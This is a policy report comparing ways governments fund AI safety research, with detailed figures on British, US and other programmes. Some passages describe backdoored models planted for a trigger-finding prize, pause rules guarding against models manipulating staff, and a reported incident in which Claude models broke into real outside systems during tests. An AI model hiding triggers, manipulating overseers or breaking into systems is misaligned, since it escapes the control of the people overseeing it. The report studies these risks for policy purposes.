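Open grants work best when nobody knows who has the right idea. This is the case in alignment theory, where a useful proposal could come from a mathematician or an economist whom no official would have thought to approach.

Grant competitions are slow even when the funder is efficient. The first round of Britain's Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 and closed six weeks later, with decisions planned for 5 to 19 November, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to improve their proposals with an assigned expert. A panel that excluded those experts then assessed the final versions, which is sensible because people who have helped write a proposal are poor judges of it.

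The project pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on their milestones. That protects the taxpayer, but a small non-profit without reserves has to find a month's salaries before it receives anything. Grants also last only a year by default, which is short for theoretical research.

Panels tend to favour proposals that are easy to assess, and nobody is responsible for making sure the projects fit together into something useful. A government could fund sixty good papers on detecting deception and still have no detector a company could use.

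### Managed programmes

DARPA gives a programme manager a problem, a budget and a deadline. The manager picks teams from universities and companies, moves money from weak teams to strong ones, and can stop a project that isn't making progress. This approach suits a clearly defined goal that no single team could reach, such as a device that proves what a data centre is being used for without revealing its owner's secrets.

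The Centre for Future Generations recommends fixed terms of five to seven years. It also approves of how ARIA, Britain's version of DARPA, makes new managers defend their plans for three months before giving them much freedom. It would consider a set of programmes worthwhile even if only a tenth of them met their goals.

A failure rate that high makes it hard to tell whether a manager is taking worthwhile risks or choosing projects badly. The blueprint also relies largely on famous successes, including GPS and the forerunner of the internet, and concedes that ARIA and its German counterpart are too young to judge. Some of DARPA's record must be due to its budget rather than its method. It had $4.1 billion to spend, compared with €256 million in 2024 for the EU's main fund for early-stage technology.

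### Free compute and model access

Renting is the quickest way to give researchers compute. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project, it offered up to £5 million of cloud-computing credits from Amazon Web Services alongside the grants.

Buying chips takes longer but can be cheaper for a government that uses them most of the time. The EU caps investment in each of its "AI factories", which provide compute to researchers and startups, at €400 million. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that this buys and connects about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, or €80,000 each. If the chips last four years, each unit costs €20,000 a year before electricity and staff, and using it only half the time doubles the cost per hour of use.

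Compute is also the easiest form of funding to divert from safety research, because researchers can use the same chips to test a model for hidden aims or to make it more capable. An allocation committee therefore has to approve specific experiments and check afterwards that researchers ran them. To give researchers access to closed models, the government needs agreements or laws as well as chips, and these should specify who may edit the findings.

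### Prizes and advance purchase commitments

With a prize, or a promise to buy a product if someone develops it, competitors bear the cost of failure.

In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney argues that prizes work when nobody can predict the winner but anyone can check the answer. By that standard, the best candidate is hardware for verifying how people use compute. A government could promise to buy a set number of devices that let a data centre run AI models but not train new ones. Interpretability also offers some suitable puzzles. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 competition to find the hidden trigger in a model they had tampered with, which was easy to judge because they already knew the trigger.

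Alignment as a whole is a poor fit for a competition. Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution in enough detail, and if the rules are slightly wrong, competitors will satisfy them without solving the problem. A panel of experts could pick the winner instead, but competitors would then have a reason to impress the panel.

Prizes also discourage sharing, because a team that publishes a half-finished idea helps its rivals, and they favour well-funded teams. Five equally good teams competing for $10 million would each win $2 million on average, so none should spend more than that. A large company can risk $2 million on a one-in-five chance, but few university groups can. Small grants at the start, and smaller prizes for partial results that teams agree to publish, would reduce both problems.

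Delaney also argues that donors with fast-growing investments gain by paying later. That matters to AI millionaires, but not to a government that borrows.

### One large laboratory

CERN exists partly because no European country wanted to pay for the largest particle accelerators alone. Many people have proposed a "CERN for AI" for the same reason, with data centres in place of accelerators. Some want a safety laboratory that would study how AI systems fail and how to prevent those failures. Others want a frontier laboratory that would build the most capable AI in the world, in the hope that a public project would be more careful than competing companies.

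A safety laboratory could train deliberately flawed models, keep them in secure buildings and stop any experiment without falling behind competitors. It would still depend on companies for the newest models, and might study problems that are already out of date. To avoid this, Hammond proposed that the government train models ahead of the companies, but the laboratory would then be developing frontier models itself.

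The most detailed European plan combines the two. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, proposed a budget of €30–35 billion over three years, with one site for researchers and one to five for computers. The later blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations puts about €25 billion of this into data centres. It reserves at least 25% of spending on compute and staff for foundational research, such as interpretability and models with mathematical guarantees.

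A quarter of the budget would be €7.5 billion to €8.75 billion, far more than any existing safety programme. But this reserve also covers work on made-up answers, which companies already have reason to fund. The other three quarters could go to large models, hardware, and applications such as managing electricity grids and automating medical laboratories. Some of that work would also improve safety, but it isn't required to. The full €35 billion is therefore too high a figure for safety research.

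A board of political representatives from the member countries would control the laboratory. The first members would be the EU, the other European Economic Area countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Two expert boards would advise the representatives, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on training and releasing models. Companies could contribute money and advice but would have no vote. A director would run daily operations, because governments that chose individual projects would be tempted to favour their own industries.

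The laboratory would publish its early models for anyone to use. If later models were too dangerous to publish, it would license them to approved companies, and it would run the most dangerous ones itself and sell access. The Centre for Future Generations recommends setting up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, an EU body that can take public and private money. EuroHPC, which has this legal form, was running ten months after it was proposed. It later had trouble hiring, which suggests that staffing the laboratory would be harder than setting it up legally.

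The budget of at most €12 billion a year now looks small. It is less than 2% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest in 2026. The blueprint argues that the richest developer doesn't always win, and points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built strong models with comparatively little money. Still, a laboratory with that budget would be much better placed to study frontier models than to build the best one.

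### Laboratories that would build the most capable AI

Other designs openly aim to build frontier AI. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wants companies and countries to merge their efforts into one civilian project. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he proposes that the members first build data centres secure enough to resist theft by a well-resourced state. They would then agree on a plan for keeping AI aligned as it became more capable, and only after that scale it "well beyond human levels of intelligence". Brundage gives no budget and admits that the lack of a detailed plan is the main obstacle to support.

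In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would start with a pilot, grow according to the results, and later absorb the remaining frontier projects. A pilot is a cheap way to test whether the members can work together, and Belfield expects the full version to be very expensive. The largest training run possible by 2030 would need about five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people, and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

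The research group Forethought thinks the model should be Intelsat, not CERN. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that people will use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any work a human can, mainly for business rather than for science or war. Intelsat, which a group of countries set up in 1964 to own a global satellite network, sold a commercial service and gave its members shares.

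Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this into a draft treaty. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what aims to give the AI or whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding countries. Members would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more existing companies to do the work. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in return for more control over the final stages.

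### Apollo or Manhattan

The United States might also do this alone. In November 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Chessen and Martell (2025) reply in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that Apollo is the better model. The two programmes cost about the same share of GDP, so the choice between them is about organisation rather than size. The army ran the Manhattan Project in secret to make one weapon, whereas a civilian agency ran Apollo in public and its technology had many other uses.

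Chessen and Martell argue that secrecy would make the public distrust AI, as the association with nuclear weapons made people distrust nuclear power. They also think secrecy would encourage China to treat AI as an arms race. An open programme could spread AI through schools, hospitals and small businesses, and they expect a country to gain more from using AI widely than from inventing it first.

The case for openness is reasonable, but the historical examples only partly support it. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima explain at least as much of the distrust of nuclear power as the bomb does. Apollo was part of a race against a rival superpower, so public, civilian management does not prevent one. Safety and security research is also only one of the seven objectives Chessen and Martell give an Apollo programme for AI, alongside others such as energy production and a national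 data infrastructure.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the United States should have a single project, but asks how to make one less dangerous. The answer has seven parts:

1. Rules and protected channels for reporting dangerous capabilities
2. Procedures for pausing
3. A board with the power to refuse
4. Internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates the risk
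5. A group that tracks rival countries and prepares for diplomacy
6. A project to develop ways of checking international agreements
7. Limits on how far AI may take over the research

The pause procedures are the most concrete part. Any member of the technical staff could have a training run stopped at once by asking a designated official. That official would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, whoever asked for the pause would have to justify it to the auditors and risk team, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to the cord that any worker at a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line.

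Development would also stop at planned points before and after the main stage of training, before staff used the model internally, and before it gained access to new systems. At each point, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going further was safe enough, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. The Manhattan Project had no comparable process. Four physicists advised its civilian committee, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding.

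Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely. A government that had set up the project to beat China would find those pauses very hard to accept. The board would have legal authority but would probably need unusual political courage to use it. Most of these features would be just as useful inside a private company, and a government could require them there without building a laboratory.

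### Whether one project would be safer

Brundage gives the main argument for a single frontier project. Several companies have similar capabilities, so each fears that a delay for safety will let another overtake it. A project with a long lead could take its time, because a small rival could not catch up even by ignoring safety. The best safety researchers and security engineers, who now work for competing companies, could also work together.

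Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that merging Western projects would probably reduce racing between Western companies, but questions the other supposed benefits. China might merge its own projects in response and try harder to steal the Western project's results. A single project would be easier to guard but a more tempting target. Regulation could slow a race between companies without merging them. Competition also has some safety benefits, since companies look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to appear responsible.

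The strongest objection to a single project is that it could concentrate power. It would be close to the president and would have no Western rival with the expertise to expose wrongdoing. Its leaders might secretly train the AI to be loyal to them. The paper's best guess is that, for this reason, centralising would do more harm than good, though it calls the question very unclear.

Forethought's 2026 treaty draft tentatively favours an international project. This can be reconciled with its earlier paper because a coalition would hold the power instead of one government. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have switches to shut down all of them. The project would also encrypt its models and divide the pieces among the founders, so running a model would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought had earlier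 asked what would stop a powerful project from ignoring its own rules, and these safeguards are a better answer than a promise. But the draft includes the encryption only "if technically feasible", and a government with 52% of the votes might not agree to switches that others could use against it.

The dispute depends on how China would respond, whether a project created to win a race could stop, and whether the checks would hold. No country has tried anything similar enough to provide evidence on these questions. The size of the subsidy also matters. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a small subsidy to one developer can do harm where a very large one helps. A €35 billion laboratory that tried to compete at the frontier would count as a small subsidy, because it would add a competitor without removing any. A government whose aim is safety research can avoid the dispute by funding a laboratory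 that never tries to lead.

### Dividing $100 million a year

Suppose a government has $100 million a year and is choosing between two aims, testing new models quickly and developing alignment theory over the long term. The example uses four unit costs:

- A government employee costs $400,000 a year, including support staff, offices and security. This is an assumption.
- An open grant costs $600,000 a year. The Alignment Project awarded just over £27 million to just over 60 projects, according to the UK AI Security Institute, which is about £450,000 each.
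- A team in a managed programme costs $1.5 million a year, the price of an AI Forge team.
- An advanced AI chip costs $25,000 a year. A GB200 contains two chips, so the European figures above imply about €10,000 a year to buy one. The rest is an allowance for electricity, staff, idle time and the supplier's profit.

| Instrument | Quick testing | Alignment theory |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute | $48 million (120 people) | $12 million (30 people) |
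| Open grants | $6 million (10 grants) | $60 million (100 grants) |
| Managed programme | $12 million (8 teams) | $15 million (10 teams) |
| Compute | $30 million (1,200 chips) | $10 million (400 chips) |
| Prizes | $4 million | $3 million |
| Large laboratory | Nothing | Nothing |
| Total | $100 million | $100 million |

Nearly half the money goes on permanent staff for quick testing, because a new model could be out of date by the time a grant panel had met. If 80 of the 120 staff work in eight teams of ten and spend half their time on four-week tests, they can complete about 50 tests a year. The other 40 build tools, protect confidential data and deal with the companies. The managed teams develop new kinds of test, and the prizes reward outsiders who find hidden behaviour in models that the institute has tampered with.

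For alignment theory, most of the money goes to people outside government, since nobody knows which approach will work. The 30 officials would help applicants, follow the results and also do some research. If each grant lasts three years instead of one, the budget still supports 100 grants at a time, but only about 33 can begin each year. Prizes could reward proofs of particular theorems, since proofs are easy to check, but someone first has to find theorems whose proof would make an AI system safer.

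A large laboratory gets nothing in either case because the European design would cost more than a hundred times the whole budget every year.

The cost of staff is the least certain of these figures, and it affects the testing programme much more than the theory programme. If competition from AI companies doubled it to $800,000 per person, the same money would employ 60 testers instead of 120 and pay for about half as many tests. The theory programme would lose 15 officials but none of its grants. A government that chooses testing should also secure access to the models before it hires 120 people.

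## The United Kingdom's programme

The United Kingdom has put most of its public money for AI safety into the AI Security Institute (AISI) and much less into grants for outside researchers. AISI's planned budget is £60 million a year, and in October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million. Only a small part of the money is identifiably for alignment, and private companies supply some of that.

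### From a taskforce to an institute

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Ministers wanted it to make these models safer and to help British industry build and adopt them. Under its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, the taskforce concentrated on safety. That November the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute.

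In June 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, promised the institute its next large sum, £240 million, in the Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. Other technology projects got much more. *UK spending review*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, mentions up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and up to £500 million for a unit to support British AI companies.

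The £240 million covers April 2026 to March 2030, at £60 million a year. The institute had £66 million the year before, so the planned funding is a 9% cut before inflation. DSIT (2025), the science and technology department that runs the institute, describes the money as enough "to maintain current operations". Over the same four years, the department plans to spend £558 million on the National Measurement System, which maintains the country's measurement standards.

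The extra £120 million is therefore significant, but HM Treasury did not say which years it covers. Spread over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise AISI's budget to £100 million a year, two-thirds more than planned. If AISI has to spend it all in one year, its budget will triple and then fall back to £60 million, which would be a bad way to run an institute that depends on permanent staff.

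### The October 2026 package

The £120 million was one of many items in the package, and the headline totals cover different items. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms combined. Four days before the Budget, EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the items in the government's announcement and got £621 million, of which £415 million was for security. The remainder includes £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies.

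| Security item | £ million | What the money pays for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | 100 | Using AI to detect and track biological threats |
| Other biosecurity | 65 | Monitoring for biological threats, and medical countermeasures against priority pathogens |
| AI Security Institute | 120 | Testing AI systems, research on their risks, technical standards |
| Vulnerability centre | 70 | AI tools that find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |
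| National Cyber Shield | 60 | AI agents for cyber defence, including a £25 million challenge fund |
| Total | 415 | |

Only AISI's £120 million, or 29% of the total, is clearly for AI safety research. The rest mostly pays for using AI to defend the country, which protects people from AI misuse but does not make any model safer.

HM Treasury does not mention alignment in its description of the security money, but AISI has an alignment team, so some of the £120 million will probably reach it. A quarter would be £30 million, or about 7% of the security total. The quarter is only an illustration, because DSIT's plans give a single figure for AISI and do not divide it between testing, alignment and other work.

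The package's emphasis on defence is a little odd given what prompted it. Hürriyet Daily News links the package to growing concern about security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. In four of them, Claude models broke into real outside systems, and Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned in its own review. Better cyber defences would limit the damage from such a model, but only alignment or control research would make it less likely to break in.

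### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the British programme that most clearly funds alignment research. The AI Security Institute (AISI) opened it in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists two problems for applicants. The first is designing AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and the second is control, which means stopping systems that do.

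The British fund, worth about $20 million, was large for the field at the time. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Coefficient Giving, Transformer's own main funder, had supported around $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. Philanthropists have since given far more. Coefficient Giving's 2026 grant to Resolution alone was about as large as the increase in AISI's budget. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, was AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project opened, so the institute now competes for senior people with organisations that donors fund on this scale.

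More than 800 applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries entered the first round. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff judged each entry on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the quality of the team, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60 of these for grants, so fewer than one applicant in thirteen was funded.

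Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. AISI describes three of the projects in some detail:

- LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building what it calls Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should give it less reason to deceive anyone. The system also keeps track of where its information came from and how far to trust it.
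- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of rules, incentives and information. They study how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what happens if designers make it deliberately forget things, which no employer can do with a human worker.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions training will settle on. Their method follows a known probability distribution, which might let researchers steer training towards the better-aligned solutions.

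All three projects are long-term and speculative, and none is likely to produce a finished safety method that companies can use soon. The Stanford project could also advance capabilities, since its researchers will test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance.

### Whose £27 million it is

New partners brought the fund to £27 million in February 2026. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the extra £12 million, and Microsoft and others gave the rest. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* also lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, several philanthropic funders, and public bodies from Canada and Australia. Subtracting OpenAI's share leaves at most £21.4 million of public money, and the other private and foreign contributions reduce the British public share further.

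AISI does not hold all of the £27 million in a single fund. The Canadian research institute CIFAR is paying for four Canadian projects, at up to $165,000 each a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). If other partners do the same, part of the £27 million consists of grants that each partner makes in its own country. This arrangement still has some value, because small funders can share AISI's reviewers. But a government that copies the scheme may not be able to spend foreign partners' money wherever it likes.

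In February both the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the government said a second round of the Alignment Project would open in the summer. By August AISI was telling applicants on its *The Alignment Project* page that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run other academic grant schemes. First-round grants last a year by default, so many of the researchers could run out of grant money in early 2027 with no new round to apply to.

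### The Challenge Fund and Safeguarded AI

AISI's Challenge Fund is smaller and quicker. It opened in March 2025 with £5 million, for grants of £50,000 to £200,000, so it could support between 25 and 100 projects. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page sets out the steps:

1. Researchers at universities and non-profits, in Britain or abroad, send a short expression of interest. AISI draws up a shortlist within two to four weeks.
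2. Shortlisted applicants spend about two weeks on a full proposal with a member of AISI's staff.
3. AISI decides within four weeks of receiving it.

On that timetable, applicants wait eight to ten weeks for a decision, while Alignment Project applicants wait at least two months after the closing date. The topics include attacks on AI safeguards, failures of AI in banks, hospitals and power grids, and human oversight of autonomous systems. Applicants must propose research that would not happen without the grant. The condition is sensible, but AISI largely has to rely on what applicants tell it to judge whether they meet it.

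AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, supported 20 projects on how AI could disrupt whole sectors of society.

Safeguarded AI, which the research agency ARIA set up in 2024, aims to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. Its budget is £59 million, more than twice the Alignment Project's. If an AI were to help run an electricity grid, for example, engineers would first build a mathematical model of the grid and specify exactly what counts as safe, such as keeping the chance of a blackout below a set limit. The AI would then propose an action together with a proof that the action stays within the limit. A simple program, which people can inspect, would check the proof. If the proof failed, a safe fallback would replace the action.

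Such a proof would be much stronger evidence than a test, because a test covers only the situations that someone thought to try. The weak point is the model of the world, since a proof about the grid is worthless if the engineers left something important out of the model. Nobody knows how to write down what counts as safe for a general assistant that talks to millions of people, so the approach looks more promising for power stations and medical devices than for chatbots.

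ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics), formal verification and the use of the tools in society, so Safeguarded AI still has its mathematical core. ARIA started the programme under the heading "Mathematics for Safe AI" but now places it under "Trust Everything, Everywhere", next to a newer programme called Scaling Trust. Safeguarded AI was still open for funding in October 2026. ARIA's whole budget will be £1.22 billion over the four years to March 2030, most of it for subjects other than AI safety.

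### What the change of name altered

The government renamed the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Unveils New UK Partnerships at London Tech Week* links the new name to the refusal by Britain and the United States to sign a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at that month's summit in Paris. Ministers said the institute would concentrate on serious risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

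The evidence suggests that alignment work has not suffered, although many people feared that it would too. Turner, in *UK Gov Launches £5M Challenge Fund to Strengthen AI Security*, described the Challenge Fund as part of the institute's "renewed security focus", but Hogarth used the launch to name alignment and human oversight as two of the field's main open questions. The Alignment Project followed a few months later. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute was recruiting for teams on alignment, human influence, chemical and biological risks, and cyber and autonomous systems, and for a red team, which attacks safeguards to find their weaknesses.

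Renaming the institute did change how researchers have to describe their work. The Alignment Project asks for ways to prevent "risks to our collective security", so someone who studies whether a model is hiding its aims can make a case for funding much more easily than someone who studies why a hiring system turns down women. If safety research includes reducing bias, as it does in the broad definition used by Bengio and colleagues, Britain dropped part of it when it renamed the institute, but it lost little on a narrower definition.

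### What AISI has found

AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. It has used that access in two lines of work that help show what a public institute can add.

The AI Security Institute tested the cyber abilities of leading open-weight and closed models. The open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

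The result matters because users can remove the safeguards from an open model. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, its developer can block that use, but an open model with the same ability may appear about half a year later. Defenders have roughly that long to repair their systems. The figures cover only cyber abilities, and a model that matches another on tests may still be less useful to a real attacker. A government can still use such an estimate to decide how quickly to replace old hospital software, and the estimate would be less credible from a developer of closed models.

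AISI also studies persuasion. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, its researchers and academic colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people, and measured how far people's opinions moved. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using larger models made less difference. The training and instructions worked largely by making the models present more information, and the most persuasive versions also made more false statements.

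A follow-up with Oxford, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), found that AI was better than champion debaters at changing minds and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more convincing because giving away money is harder than moving a slider on a survey. In everyday life, though, people can close the window or ignore the message, so neither study shows how much AI would change an election.

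If extra training matters more than model size, as the first study suggests, testing the version a company plans to sell could understate what someone else could do with an open model. Testers would need to train models for persuasion themselves, which costs more, and they would have to keep the resulting models secure.

### Nvidia's compute and the companies' credits

Private companies are offering the British programme substantial support, mostly in kind. Nvidia has promised $250 million of computing time over five years. That is $50 million (about £37 million) a year, more than half of AISI's planned annual budget.

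Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* that Nvidia had signed no contracts for the promised compute and had yet to agree on the suppliers, technical design or commercial terms. Researchers would use Nvidia's chips through its partner cloud companies, along with Nvidia's software for running agents. The gift would therefore also bring business to the partners and users to the software, and it could cost Nvidia much less than $250 million.

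Fifty million dollars could still be very useful. If an advanced chip costs about $25,000 a year to use, that sum would pay for 2,000 of them for a year. Bristol's Isambard supercomputer, which serves researchers in many fields, has about 5,000 older chips.

Some of this computing time may not go to safety research in the strict sense. Nvidia says most of it is for the wider safety community, with a portion for three university groups. According to Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026), Imperial College London will work on safety engineering and robotics, the Oxford group develops ways for AI to learn, adapt and work with people, and the University College London group explores new open-source designs for AI. The Oxford and University College London groups could use the chips for safety research, but their usual subjects would also make AI more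 capable.

OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is putting in. With Nvidia's promised support, the companies' contributions come to about £386 million, close to the £415 million of public money for security. But the companies chose that valuation themselves, the credits have a maximum but no minimum, and scientists can't pay salaries with the credits or Nvidia's support. The credits are also for detecting biological threats, so they add nothing to research on making models safe.

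### Whether the support compromises independence

Critics worry that a government cannot test companies impartially while it relies on their gifts. When OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project, Capacity's *OpenAI Microsoft boost UK Alignment Project* reported warnings about relying too much on foreign technology companies, and quoted the head of Civo, a British cloud provider. Civo has a commercial interest because it competes with Microsoft and Amazon, but the worry is reasonable.

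OpenAI replied that its money would not influence which projects AISI chose and would only allow more approved teams to receive grants, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. That is a good answer to the fear that OpenAI would choose the projects, but a weaker one to the fear that AISI will avoid annoying a donor. At the average grant of £450,000, OpenAI's contribution pays for about 12 of the 60 projects, and the company is free not to give again.

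AISI is better protected, because the state pays its core budget and it could keep testing if every private partner left. Its greater weakness is that its access to models has rested largely on voluntary agreements. The Biosecurity Lab is more exposed, because if its scientists build their detection tools around two companies' models, they may find it expensive to switch when the free credits run out. The government could reduce that risk now by requiring the lab's tools to work with at least one open model.

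Some members of the Alignment Project's advisory board have potential conflicts of interest. Bengio is a member, and his organisation, LawZero, was among the grantees. Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. These ties don't show that anyone acted improperly, and outside reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals. The field has so few senior people that almost any board able to judge the work would have similar ties. AISI could easily address most of the problem by publishing which members stepped aside from which decisions.

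## Programmes in the United States, Canada, Europe and Asia

Outside Britain, most of the sums governments have published for AI safety are small. The United States gives its institute $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Governments also tend to fund model testing more than alignment. Several mention safety in much larger general AI programmes without saying how much of the budget it will get.

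The table lists the sums that are most clearly for safety. The dollar figures are rough conversions.

| Country or bloc | Programme | Sum | In US dollars | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | US CAISI | Up to $10 million | $10 million | 2026 fiscal year |
| Canada | Canadian CAISI | C$50 million | $36 million | Five years from 2024 |
| European Union | AI Office contracts for safety testing | €9.08 million | $11 million | 2025 tender |
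| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, which became the AI safety institute | S$50 million | $39 million | From 2022 |
| India | "Safe and trusted" part of the IndiaAI Mission | ₹205 million | $2.4 million | Five years from 2024 |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million | $20 million | From 2026 |

The table omits ordinary science grants, which also pay for some safety research. In the larger countries, they may well add up to more than the institute receives.

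### US CAISI's budget

US CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency inside the Commerce Department. In instructions for the 2026 fiscal year, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million on expanding that work through the centre. The $10 million is only a maximum, so NIST could have spent very little on the centre and still complied.

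NIST gives a figure of $11.0 million for the centre, and IFP estimated its operating budget at $15 million. The difference may be money from elsewhere in NIST. If each employee costs $400,000 a year, $10 million pays for 25 people, while AISI has more than 100 technical staff.

The Trump administration has asked Congress for $28.0 million in 2027. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, list what the centre would do with it:

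- lead American testing of commercial AI systems, including for cyber, chemical and biological threats
- analyse China's frontier models and their vulnerabilities
- assess the state of AI progress
- speed up AI innovation and the adoption of American AI abroad.

The first item is safety research on almost any definition and the last is trade promotion, but the presentation does not show how the money would be split between them. The same request would expand the centre while cutting funding for NIST's laboratories by 14%.

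Congress decides, and the two chambers are far apart from the president on the science agencies.

| | Enacted for 2026 | President's request for 2027 | House bill | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISI | Up to $10 million | $28 million | Not in the summary | Not in the summary |
| NIST as a whole | $1.85 billion | $854 million | $1.3 billion | $1.1 billion |
| National Science Foundation | About $8.75 billion | About $4 billion | $7 billion | $8.8 billion |

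The NSF figures for 2026, the president's request and the House bill are based on AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026), which describes the request as a 54% cut and the House bill as a cut of about a fifth. The Senate figures come from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. About $660 million of NIST's total for 2026 was for projects requested by individual members of Congress, so NIST's own budget would fall by less than the total in the table.

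The 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing bills for it on 12 November, and the House and Senate then had to agree on a single version. An agency that does not know its budget until well into the year can hardly compete with AI companies for staff.

Some members of Congress want to put the centre into law, which would make it harder for a later administration to close. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee unanimously approved a bill to do this. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, less than the $28 million the president requested. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

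The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He acknowledged that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. That cap may matter as much as the budget, since a testing body with plenty of money but few experts would spend most of it on contractors.

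### How US CAISI's job has changed

The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into US CAISI, which the title of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". By March 2026 it had five areas of focus, which did not include alignment, according to NIST (2026). Two were about promoting AI adoption at home and abroad. The others were tracking competition with China, helping companies deploy American AI securely, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

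In May the government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) describes this as a sharp change from its earlier emphasis on rapid innovation. In June Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary for developers (Newsday, 2026). *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) interprets the order and a national security memorandum from the same week as signs of a more cautious government.

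A month is generous compared with the week or two that testers often get. But the centre would need many more testers to make good use of a month on every important model, and its budget for the year was still about $10 million.

On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of an era of "super intelligence". US CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The House bill, which predates the order, would call it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

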